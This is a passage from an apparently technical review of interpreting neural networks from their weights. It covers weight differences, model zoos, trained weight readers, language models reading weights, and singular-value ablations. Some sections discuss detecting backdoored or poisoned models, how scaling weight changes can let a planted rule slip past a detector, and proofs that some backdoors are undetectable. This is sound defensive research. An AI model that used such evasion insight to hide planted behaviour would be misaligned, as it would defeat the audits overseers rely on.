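An analyst may also subtract the wrong weights, or weights from too early a version of the model. Zou and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with the text model Qwen3-4B-Base. In one type of attention matrix, the difference in layers 2 to 20 was 140–150% of the size of the original weights, and the correlation between old and new weights was close to zero. They interpret this as deep restructuring. The difference between two unrelated matrices of equal size would be √2 times the size of either, or 141%, so in those layers subtraction cancels almost nothing and leaves the old weights in the result with their signs reversed. Two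 other models descended from Qwen3-4B-Base differed from it by about 20%, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Checking the correlation first takes seconds and shows whether a subtraction makes sense.

Weight decay causes a milder version of the same problem. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, ten thousand training steps shrink every old weight by about 1%, which adds −0.01·W_before to the difference. If the old matrix has a singular value of 50, this term has a singular value of 0.5 that is unrelated to the new examples.

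Long fine-tuning also mixes lessons together in the singular vectors. Suppose that two lessons each add a piece of strength 1, with perpendicular input directions but output directions a and b whose cosine is 0.5. The singular values of the sum are 1.22 and 0.71, and the corresponding output directions are a + b and a − b. The first has a cosine of 0.87 with both a and b, and neither matches a single lesson. Commercial chat models learn hundreds of things during fine-tuning, so many of their singular vectors are probably blends. Comparing copies of a model saved at short intervals during fine-tuning would help separate the lessons, but companies seldom publish these copies.

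Finally, a direction may reflect the form of the training data. To check for this, an analyst can compare the change with one from a run that used the same format for a different lesson. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) describes a suitable measure. If V₁ and V₂ contain the k leading input directions of two weight changes as columns, then

overlap = (1/k) · (sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂)

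This measure is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the sets are perpendicular to each other. For two random sets of 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 0.004.

*Domain Arithmetic* (2026) used a similar measure on models that control robots. Weight changes from the same task overlapped strongly even when the surroundings differed. Those from different tasks overlapped slightly more when the surroundings were the same, so the weight changes reflected the surroundings as well as the task. In a language model, the equivalent of the surroundings might be numbered lists or a fixed opening phrase in the training examples. Weight arithmetic cancels the effect of such features only if it is equally strong in the examples of the trait and of its opposite.

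## Training a second model to read weights

Shin and colleagues trained a second model on an image network's weights to identify the classes the network had learned from. Researchers can use this approach without knowing in advance what a rule looks like in the weights. They train a large collection of networks, called a model zoo, under known conditions and label each network with a known property, such as its accuracy or the class it recognises. They then train the second model, or reader, to predict the label from the weights or their summary statistics, and test it on networks that weren't used to train it.

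### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) built an early zoo of about 120,000 networks for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. Each was an image classifier with only 4,970 weights, trained on one of four datasets of small greyscale images. For each dataset, they drew about 30,000 random combinations of settings, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the initialisation method.

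Their best reader did not receive the individual weights. For each of the four layers, they took the weights and the added constants separately and computed the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and three percentiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th). This gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network, from which a collection of decision trees predicted accuracy on new images. They scored the predictions by

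R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reader / mean squared error of always predicting the average)

| Input to the reader | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 statistics, layer by layer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without any weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

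The readers did better with the 56 statistics than with the full weights, although the statistics contain less information. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the readers could not compute percentiles from the weights, and that they learn more easily from fewer inputs.

These scores are high partly because many of the networks had learned nothing. Suppose half the networks in a zoo have an accuracy of exactly 10%, and the other half average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A reader that can only distinguish failed networks from successful ones would have an R² of 0.97. In the real zoo, the largest constant in the last layer was enough to do this for the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the optimisers Adam or RMSProp. It was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. All the constants had started at zero, so the largest one may simply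 show whether training got going.

A reader trained on networks from one image collection could also rank networks from another. Kendall's rank correlation between its ranking and their true accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.80. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs of networks are in the right order. The correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.59 for 216 much larger networks, and was slightly higher for accuracy on the training images. Networks in the original zoo did not overfit, so a reader trained on them could not learn to distinguish fitting the training data from generalising.

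### Traces of the training settings

In *Classifying the Classifier*, from the same year, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues tried to recover a network's training settings from its weights. They trained 16,000 image classifiers and saved 20 snapshots of each during training, for a total of 320,000. The networks differed in their training images, optimiser, activation function, initialisation and, in most cases, architecture.

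One type of reader received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of a typical network, and could still recognise many of the settings. Initialisation was easiest to recognise, followed by the activation function and the optimiser. The training images were generally harder to recognise than these three.

For a simple reader that used separate statistics for each layer, the best clues to the training images were extreme differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer, where filters detect edges. Most of the clues to the optimiser were in the constants of the convolutional layers. Traces of the initialisation faded fastest in the first and last layers, but they were still easy to find at the end of training.

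### How a reader can be right for the wrong reason

If the label correlates with a training setting, the second model can learn to recognise the setting instead of the rule each network learned. Suppose a model zoo contains 500 networks that recognise cars by their wheels, all trained with Adam, and 500 that recognise them by their windows, all trained with plain gradient descent. A second model that detects only the optimiser would classify every network correctly, including new ones trained the same way. If the researchers had used both optimisers equally often for each rule, it would be right only half the time.

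A less obvious problem arises when networks that differ only in their random seed end up in both the training and test sets. Unterthiner and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, who trained three networks with different seeds for each combination of settings and did not keep the three together when splitting the collection. The label was the gap between training and test accuracy, which had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ between seeds and 10⁻³ across the whole collection. A second model could recognise a test network's settings and repeat the gap of a training network with the same settings. It would reach an R² of about 0.98 without learning anything about why networks generalise. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided the problem by using one seed per combination.

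Several ways of dividing a zoo can expose such shortcuts.

| Split between training and test networks | What a much lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| All seeds of one combination of settings stay on the same side | The reader had been recognising near-copies. |
| One optimiser or initialisation method appears only in the test set | It had relied on traces of the training method. |
| All descendants of one pretrained model stay on the same side | It had relied on resemblance to the ancestor. |
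| One dataset or architecture appears only in the test set | What it learned does not carry over to new data or designs. |

Predicting the label from the settings alone also provides a useful baseline. In the zoo of Unterthiner and colleagues, this gave an R² of 0.934 for CIFAR-10, so only the improvement from 0.934 to 0.984 is clearly due to the weights.

Even with identical settings, tasks may differ in difficulty, as they did in Kurtenbach and Shamir's collection, and a reader may then detect the difficulty instead of the rule. Comparing networks of similar accuracy would reduce the problem.

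### Readers that allow for reordering

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe how readers have developed since 2020. The early ones treated the weights as an ordinary list of numbers, so they could give different answers for two copies of a network whose hidden neurons were in a different order. Later designs rule this out. For a network with one hidden layer, a simple version is

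prediction = f(sum over hidden neurons of g(incoming weights, constant, outgoing weights))

where f and g are functions that the reader learns. The sum is the same in any order, so the prediction is too. Deep Weight-Space Networks and Neural Functional Networks, both from 2023, extend the idea to networks with several layers.

Other readers treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them. Some also allow for neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have been rescaled. Atkinson notes that graph readers tend to be slow and need a lot of memory, while the layer-based designs need careful work for each new architecture. A simpler approach is to add copies of every network to the zoo with their neurons reordered.

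Han and colleagues report that transformers remain difficult because their weights are linked in more complicated ways, and that building one reader for many different architectures is still largely unsolved. None of these designs prevents the reader from learning the wrong thing, such as the trace of an initialisation method, which can be the same whatever order a layer's neurons are in.

### Naming the class a network recognises

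Atkinson's project, which David Bau advised, tested whether a second model could use a network's weights to identify what the network recognises. Atkinson started with SqueezeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 1.2 million weights. He kept its early layers, replaced 400,000 later weights with random values, and retrained the network to distinguish one ImageNet class from the other 999. He did this 60,000 times, or about 60 times per class. The second model was a transformer with 400 million parameters.

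At first, the correct class was among the reader's top ten predictions for 47% of new networks. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each training network raised this to 86.2%, and the reader's top prediction was correct 71.3% of the time. Random guessing would place the correct class in the top ten 1% of the time and first 0.1% of the time.

These results are impressive, and it is hard to see how a shortcut could explain them. All the networks came from the same pretrained model, and differences in difficulty could hardly separate a thousand classes. Because Atkinson kept the early layers, each input to the first retrained layer has the same meaning in every network, so a reader can learn from examples which inputs go with cars. But the reader outputs only "car", which does not show whether the network uses wheels or windows. The zoo would need networks labelled with the rule each one uses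 for a reader to learn that.

Atkinson trained tiny networks to read strings of letters. Some were trained to accept any string made up only of the letter a, and others to accept only those with an even number of a's. A second model learned to tell the two rules apart from the networks' weights, but it needed many examples. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. The even-number rule is harder to learn, so the second model may have detected the difficulty of the task rather than the rule.

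He also tested the ImageNet reader on networks that recognise two classes instead of one.

| Guesses considered | At least one class found | Both classes found | Both found by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.8% | 1.4% | below 0.1% |
| 10 | 56.0% | 8.1% | below 0.1% |
| 100 | 93.2% | 45.7% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 87.1% | 25% |

The reader ranked both classes in its top ten only 8.1% of the time. If it had found each class as reliably as it did in the one-class networks, and independently of the other, this figure would have been about 74%. The shortfall may be partly because its training always rewarded identifying a single class. Still, a reader that can't reliably identify both classes is unlikely to reveal what structure they share.

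Another test shuffled the neurons in a layer without reordering the next layer's weights to match, which breaks the network but hardly changes its weight statistics. A reader that had learned to infer the network's behaviour should then do no better than chance, while one that used only layer statistics should be unaffected. After Atkinson scrambled one layer, the reader still did much better than chance, but it got worse with each additional scrambled layer. It may have been using the weights of individual neurons, which can still show which early features the network relied on even when the neurons no longer work together.

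### Class information that simple comparisons miss

Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed*, asked whether networks of the same class have similar weights, or whether the similarity appears only inside the reader. Each network stores one photograph and, given a position in it, outputs the colour there. A reader classified the photographs from the networks' weights with 58.6% to 63.2% accuracy across six versions of the experiment.

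They predicted each network's class from the five networks with the most similar weights, and were right only 21–29% of the time. Using the reader's late-layer internal states instead of the weights raised this to 52–56%. They also tried forcing networks of the same class to have more similar weights. On average, this raised the score for the weights from 23.8% to 25.7% but lowered the reader's accuracy from 61.7% to 59.2%. In a comparison with matched seeds, the score for the weights hardly changed and the reader's accuracy still fell.

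Much of the useful information was in the neurons' bias terms. Neutralising these lowered the second model's accuracy by 13.5 to 20.3 points, while making a comparable change to another weight of each neuron shifted it by less than one point.

Comparing networks by distance could therefore suggest that their weights contain little information about classes, even when a trained reader can find a good deal. However, Guo and colleagues trained the reader together with the procedure that produces the networks. The procedure may have learned to put class information into the constants because this reader could use it there, and ordinary training does not reward doing so. The networks also store pictures, so the experiment does not show where a classifier stores its rules.

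### Language models as readers

General-purpose language models can read some weights without being trained on a model zoo. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026), Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a network's weights that the network played Pong.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment with four game-playing networks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The task was easier than it sounds, because every first-layer weight belonged to a known square on a 10 by 10 board and a known kind of object, such as an obstacle or a target. If an object never appears on a square during training,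 the weights for that square stay small, so people can also see the game's layout in a simple map of weight sizes.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered the layout each time but mostly failed to recover how the games worked. It identified Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid trying to hit a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly but called the game Frogger and never reported that the spaceship was firing.

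*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a harder test, in which the input channels were labelled only red, green and blue. Claude Opus 5.5 was given every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, printed as text, and asked what the classifiers had learned from. Claude had no tools and could not run the classifiers.

| Training images | Network accuracy | Opus 5.5's answer |
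|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82–84% | CIFAR-10, with all ten classes correct when asked for them |
| Japanese characters | 98% | handwritten digits |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 |
| Satellite photographs | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animals, with none of the six classes correct |

The model tended to name famous datasets whether or not they were right. In the satellite network, it correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees".

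In CIFAR-10, vehicles are normally at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six, and the signs of the output weights separate the two groups. In the most informative test, the vehicles were moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 still found the correct grouping, but it assumed the usual class order, and its interpretations of all nine class pairs it examined were wrong. It had therefore read a real grouping of the classes from the weights and supplied their names from memory. An analyst could find the same grouping without a language model, because it is also the strongest direction in the output weights after their average is subtracted. Most of these tests were run only once, so they show ways the model can fail but don't measure how often it does.

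Language models read weights better when they have tools. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) let models analyse a network's weights numerically but not run the network. Its ten tasks included naming the environment a network had learned in and identifying what fine-tuning had taught it. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. The benchmark can regenerate its networks with new seeds and reordered neurons, so models can't rely on remembering published weights.

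Researchers can also train a language model specifically to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a model with three billion parameters to calculate the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to process a whole feed-forward block in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its input to its result, and a classifier that used only this input also scored 45%. The model had learned a shortcut that did not involve reading the weights. After the researchers limited it to individual matrix multiplications and used ordinary code for the other steps, it reached 99% accuracy on new networks.

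They then trained a reader on networks with harmless faults and tested it on backdoors, which were not in its training data. Its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.89 for four kinds of attack, while the AUC of the best hand-made statistic ranged from 0.45 to 0.93. Starting the reader from the model that had learned to calculate outputs lowered the overall AUC from 0.81 to 0.73. This suggests that the reader detected unusual weight statistics rather than predicting what the networks would do.

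Astra had a similar limitation when Goworek and colleagues asked it to find a poisoned language model from printed weights. It picked the poisoned one of two models in all 10 runs when the poisoning had happened throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning. Guessing would get at least 7 right about one time in six. Astra never identified the trigger or its effect.

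The same team did see language models recover a complete rule from weights, but the network had not been trained. Astra had written its weights to play Breakout, using only 815 non-zero values out of 20,486. Astra and Opus 5.5, working separately, each translated the weights into a short program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was easy to translate because Astra had built it from a few explicit steps, such as predicting where the ball will land. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight non-zero and does nothing to keep such steps separate.

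## Checking a weight finding against behaviour

When Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with reordered classes, it found a real division between two groups of classes but gave the groups the wrong names. Running the network on a few photographs would have revealed the mistake.

An analyst can check a finding by using it to predict how the network will behave on new inputs, then testing the prediction. Removing the suspected structure is a stronger test because it shows whether the network depends on that structure. The strongest test is to train matched networks that differ only in one planted rule and see whether the method can tell them apart.

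### Predicting before looking

An analyst who thinks a classifier recognises cars by their wheels should write down, before testing it, that it will miss cars whose wheels are buried in snow and call an open cart a car. The prediction has to come first because almost any result can be explained afterwards. If the classifier misses the snowy cars, an analyst who thought it recognised cars by their windows could blame frost on the glass.

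A correct prediction is also weak evidence for a weight finding if someone could have made it without the weights. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares predictions made with and without interpretability tools. The researchers fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used between one and four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without a tool's output.

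Some of the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, and asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. All of these tools examine a model while it runs, so the benchmark does not directly test weight statistics, but it does show that a tool may add little to ten plain observations.

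Even a good prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Suppose we predict that a classifier that relies on wheels will fail on photographs where deep snow hides them. A classifier that relies on roads would fail on the same photographs, because the snow hides the road too.

### Removing one piece of a matrix

To test a direction, the analyst subtracts its component σuvᵀ from the weight matrix, runs the network again and measures how much performance drops on each class. Removing a fur direction should lower performance on cats and dogs but have little effect on cars. If performance drops on every class, the removal may have disrupted the layer as a whole. Removing a random component of the same size gives a baseline for that kind of disruption.

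The small network for cars, cats and dogs has three pieces. The table shows how far the right answer leads after each removal. The results for dogs are the same as those for cats, with "cat" and "dog" swapped.

| Piece removed | Singular value | Car photo: car's lead | Cat photo: lead over car | Cat photo: lead over dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| animals against cars | 3.23 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
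| mostly wheels, raising car | 1.88 | 1 | 4.42 | 1 |
| cats against dogs | 1.00 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

Removing the largest piece changes none of the answers, although the score for cats is then only slightly higher than the score for cars. If the smallest piece is removed instead, the network can't tell cats from dogs, but cars are unaffected. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to which answers depend on it.

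### Removing singular values from image classifiers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, physicists at Leipzig University, have studied the effect of removing whole ranges of singular values. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), they first tested how much of a trained matrix still looks random. In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve, and neighbouring singular values have a characteristic spacing. Most of the spectrum matched both patterns, even in fully trained image classifiers. Only the singular vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated, which suggested that they held the learned information and the rest of the spectrum was noise.

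The same three researchers, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), then tested this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measuring accuracy. In one convolutional layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they could remove about 90% of the values before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. When the network had memorised random labels instead, accuracy fell sharply after they removed only about 30%.

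The rule was therefore in the largest singular values, while the memorised labels also depended on the intermediate ones. The singular vectors for those intermediate values looked random, so part of the spectrum can look like noise and still store training examples.

In networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues got larger gains by also shrinking the big singular values, because noise inflates them. Neither step helped networks that had kept training long after they had fitted every label. They think the rule and the noise had by then mixed throughout the spectrum.

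Thamm and colleagues described a case where the random-matrix tests must fail. Suppose one network has random weights and a second learns to imitate it perfectly. The second network's weights look random too, even though it has learned everything there was to learn.

A milder version of this occurred in their own experiments. They trained a network in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move, and its spectrum looked almost unchanged. It still classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training. Resetting one layer to its initial weights lowered the lazy network's accuracy to 42.3%. They take the small drop as a sign that the layer held little information, but training that layer still added about eight points of accuracy without visibly changing the spectrum. Subtracting the initial weights did reveal a few learned directions.

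### Small singular values in transformers

The picture of a few informative singular values above a noisy bulk fits transformers less well. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the singular values of each weight matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then removed one group at a time from all the matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

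In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the singular values always did serious damage. In the feed-forward matrices, though, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. There was a hint of this in the spectrum, where some of these small values fell below the range expected for a random matrix. A search for only large outliers would have missed them. Their singular vectors also lined up with the main directions of the model's activations.

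Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the smallest tenth of these values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

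The researchers conclude that small values matter mainly once a model has been fine-tuned. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage if the values are removed beforehand, but not if they are removed afterwards. Removing Pythia's smallest values also harmed the model without any fine-tuning. Even so, deleting the low end of a finished model's spectrum as noise could delete something it learned late, possibly including its safety training.

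An experiment in the paper's appendix shows that removal can also mislead, because it can destroy a network's accuracy even when the affected layers were never trained. The researchers trained two image classifiers of the same design, but froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from those two layers until the total had fallen by 80%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only to 50%, while the frozen one did no better than guessing.

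The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the network depended on them completely because the later layers had adapted to their particular random values. If removing a component damages the network's performance, that is evidence that the network uses the component. To show that training produced the component, the analyst also needs the initial weights or a matched network for comparison.

### What a weight does depends on the input

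A small singular value can have a large effect because the layer multiplies it by the input's component along the corresponding right singular vector, v. The weights alone don't determine that component, since it also depends on the input. If the component is 20, a singular value of 0.5 adds 10 to the output. A singular value of 3 adds only 0.3 if its component is 0.1.

The effect of a single weight also depends on the input. In the car network, the weight of −1 from fur to car has no effect on an ordinary photograph of a car. If a furry dog is looking out of the window, the fur feature lowers the car score from 2 to 1 and raises the cat score to 2, so the network no longer answers "car". The complete weights determine the network's output for every possible photograph, but predicting how it will behave in use also requires knowing how often dogs appear in photographs of cars.

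A middle course is to multiply each weight by the signal that passes through it, one class at a time. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the contribution of input neuron j to neuron i:

N_ij = w_ij a_j

Here w_ij is the weight and a_j is the activation of neuron j. For each image, they mark a connection as significant if its contribution passes a threshold, and for each class they record how often this happens. If a connection is significant in a share p of the images of one class and a share r of those of another, it adds

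p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

to the distance between the classes. A connection that is significant for 60% of cats and 40% of cars adds 0.08, and one that is equally common in both adds nothing.

The researchers compared untrained networks, trained networks and one that had memorised random labels. They also used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes.

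| Network | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| InceptionV3, random labels | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| InceptionV3, true labels | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| ResNet-50, true labels | 0.227 | 0.078 |

Memorising random labels hardly changed the average distance between classes, while training on true labels raised it more than fortyfold in InceptionV3. Three alternative measures, two of which used activations alone, followed no consistent pattern and sometimes showed more separation in untrained networks than in trained ones.

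The threshold makes the result harder to interpret, however. As printed, a connection is significant if

|N_ij| > n · (sum over k of N_ik)

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. When the contributions to a neuron add up to less than zero, every one of its connections passes. When they add up to more than zero, almost none can, because n is large. The measure is then close to a record of which neurons receive a negative total, and that is a property of activations. The untrained vision transformer fits this reading, since exactly half of its connections counted as significant for every image. The code may use a different threshold, but the claim that the combination with weights is what matters needs another test.

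The contributions themselves are more useful than this summary for finding structure shared across classes. In the toy network, the fur weights contribute 2 to cat and 2 to dog on photographs of either animal, and nothing on ordinary photographs of cars. A table of average contributions by class would show the network using a shared feature, which neither the weights nor the activations show alone. However, the analyst needs images of every class and learns nothing about kinds of image missing from the collection.

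### A planted-rule experiment

Some tests fail because nobody decided beforehand what their result would mean. In one short research project, three trainees asked when two networks "do the same thing" internally. They trained 20 networks to return the first of five bits and 20 to return an arbitrary bit memorised for each input. They expected the memorising networks to resemble one another more, since there should be fewer ways to store a lookup table. They measured resemblance by the information shared between layers.

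The researchers realised only after running the experiment that they had tested "a proxy for a theory with a proxy for a result". Their similarity score did not reach its maximum when they compared a network with itself. The outcome went against their prediction, but they couldn't tell whether the theory or the measurement was at fault. A planted rule removes much of this doubt, because the experimenter knows the right answer.

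To test whether a weight statistic can identify a rule that covers several classes, one could use CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Each photograph gets a small red or green patch, either round or square, in one corner. Three groups of networks are trained on the same photographs with different patches.

| Group | Patch colour | Patch shape | Rule on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
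| Colour | green on 95% of animals and 5% of vehicles | random | green means animal |
| Shape | random | round on 95% of animals and 5% of vehicles | round means animal |
| Control | random | random | none |

Green patches and round patches each make up 59% of the total in every group, so only their relation to the classes differs. All the labels stay correct, which makes the task harder than finding a backdoor, whose false labels produce the high average weight.

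*Cluster Paths* (2025) used a similar cue to test a method that groups a network's internal states. The classifier was trained on animal pictures in which the colour of a patch indicated the correct class. The groups matched the classes with a purity of 0.96 on ordinary test images, but only 0.54 when the patch colours were random, so the method had detected the patch cue.

The analyst first has to confirm that the networks learned their rules, by showing each network the same vehicles with a green patch and with a red one. In the colour group, the green patch should raise the share of "animal" answers sharply, say by 50 percentage points. In the other two groups, the difference should be under 5 points. If many networks fail this check, the analyst needs to change the cue before looking at the weights.

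Four hundred seeds would be enough. For each seed, the experimenter trains one network in each of the three groups, using the same starting weights and order of examples, for a total of 1,200 small networks. The analyst uses all three networks from each of 100 seeds to choose a statistic and a threshold, and reserves the networks from the other 300 seeds for the final test. If the method flags none of the 300 reserved control networks, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. With only 50 control networks, the same result would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

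The analyst should also compare the method with three baselines. The first uses only each network's accuracy and weight norm. The second applies the same statistic after shuffling the weights within each layer. The third runs the network on test images for the same amount of computing time, without reading the weights. The analyst should then split the control networks randomly into two halves and check whether the method reports a difference between them. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies this kind of check to methods for auditing language models' answers. It builds datasets in which the effect in question is absent, so everything a method flags is a false alarm.

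The experimenter should write down what counts as failure before training starts. Reasonable conditions, applied to the reserved seeds, would be:

- The method picks out the colour network from a colour and shape pair less than 75% of the time. Guessing would reach 56% in only about one experiment in fifty.
- Accuracy and weight norm, or the shuffled weights, do equally well.
- The method flags more than 1% of the control networks.
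- Removing the direction it identifies weakens the effect of the patch no more than removing a random direction of the same size.
- The method fails on a new cue, such as a striped border, that played no part in choosing the statistic.

The comparison between colour and shape matters most. A statistic that separates both groups from the controls but not from each other shows that a network has a shortcut, but not which one. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a pilot run should adjust the 95% until the two groups are about equally accurate. Otherwise the statistic may reflect how hard each cue is to learn. Pooling networks of different depths could also make a real trend appear reversed, as happened with tail exponents.

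Planting a rule cleanly is harder in a language model, because fine-tuning also changes other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando*. On a test of general conversation, these models achieved 85.7% of the original model's score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. The researchers repaired much of the damage by retraining the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

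An interpretability tool may look weak because planting the behaviour damaged the model. The logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate states by comparing them with its output vectors, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, its success at revealing the planted behaviour had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. Planted and control models should therefore match in their other abilities as well as in how often they show the behaviour.

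One of their remedies is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_before + q · W_after

Scaling ΔW, the difference from the original weights, by a factor q < 1 shrinks every singular value by the same factor but leaves the singular vectors unchanged. At q = 0.3, a detector that looks for large singular values could therefore miss a rule it would have found at q = 1, even if the behaviour survives. Tests of such a detector should use several values of q.

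### False alarms when the rule is rare

Planted-rule experiments usually contain about as many networks with the rule as without it. Outside the laboratory, the rule may be rare. Take a test that catches 98% of the models that have a rule and raises false alarms on 4% of the others, roughly the rates that Fields and colleagues reported for polygon triggers. If one model in 100 has the rule, then among 10,000 models:

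- 100 have the rule, and the test flags 98 of them.
- 9,900 do not, and the test flags 396 of them.

Only 98 of the 494 alarms are right, or about 20%. In general, if a share p of models has the rule, the share of correct alarms is

0.98p / (0.98p + 0.04(1 − p))

| Models with the rule | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

A test that looks excellent in a balanced experiment can perform poorly in a search for something rare. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Fields and colleagues also reported results with 1% false alarms and 8% misses. At those rates, if one model in 100 had the property being tested for, 48% of the alarms would be correct.

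The test is still useful for deciding where to look. It flags 494 of the 10,000 models, and only about one in 4,750 of the rest has the rule. An analyst could then reserve methods that need more computation, such as searching for a trigger by running the model, for the flagged ones. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 86% of the models flagged by both would have the rule. Two statistics from the same output layer are unlikely to be independent, since one oddly trained class could cause both to flag a model. A behavioural test is a better second test because its errors tend to have different causes.

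Trying many statistics on one model creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of 20 independent statistics has a 5% false-alarm rate, a model without the rule has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

### A network with every weight known

In 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that came with a neural network and all its weights. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student called Alex solved it. The network gave 0 for almost every input, so trying random inputs revealed almost nothing. All its weights were whole numbers, so Alex could tell that someone had designed it by hand.

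The last two layers were readable. They compared 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets, using the following formula for each number v and its target t:

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. The network gave a positive answer only if all 16 matched. But this did not show what the thousands of earlier layers computed.

Alex simplified the network from about two million nodes to 75,000 and gave the result to programs that solve systems of logical constraints, but the programs couldn't finish. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks and guessed that the network might be computing a hash function, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a fixed-length number and is very hard to reverse. To find out which one, he ran the network on some text and compared its second-to-last layer with the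 output of common hash functions, and it matched MD5.

The weights suggested that the network computed MD5, and running it confirmed this, but only partly. A few successful comparisons on short texts could not show whether the network also matched MD5 on longer ones. Alex later found that its output differed from MD5 on inputs longer than 32 characters, a bug its designers hadn't known about.

Trained networks lack such tidy whole numbers and repeating blocks, but people have worked out hidden rules in some small ones. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes how a team inferred the labelling rule of a trained image network, then tested the explanation by intervening on the network. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights can find certain hidden behaviours. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning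 Models* (2022) proved this for some classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved it for a class of deep networks.
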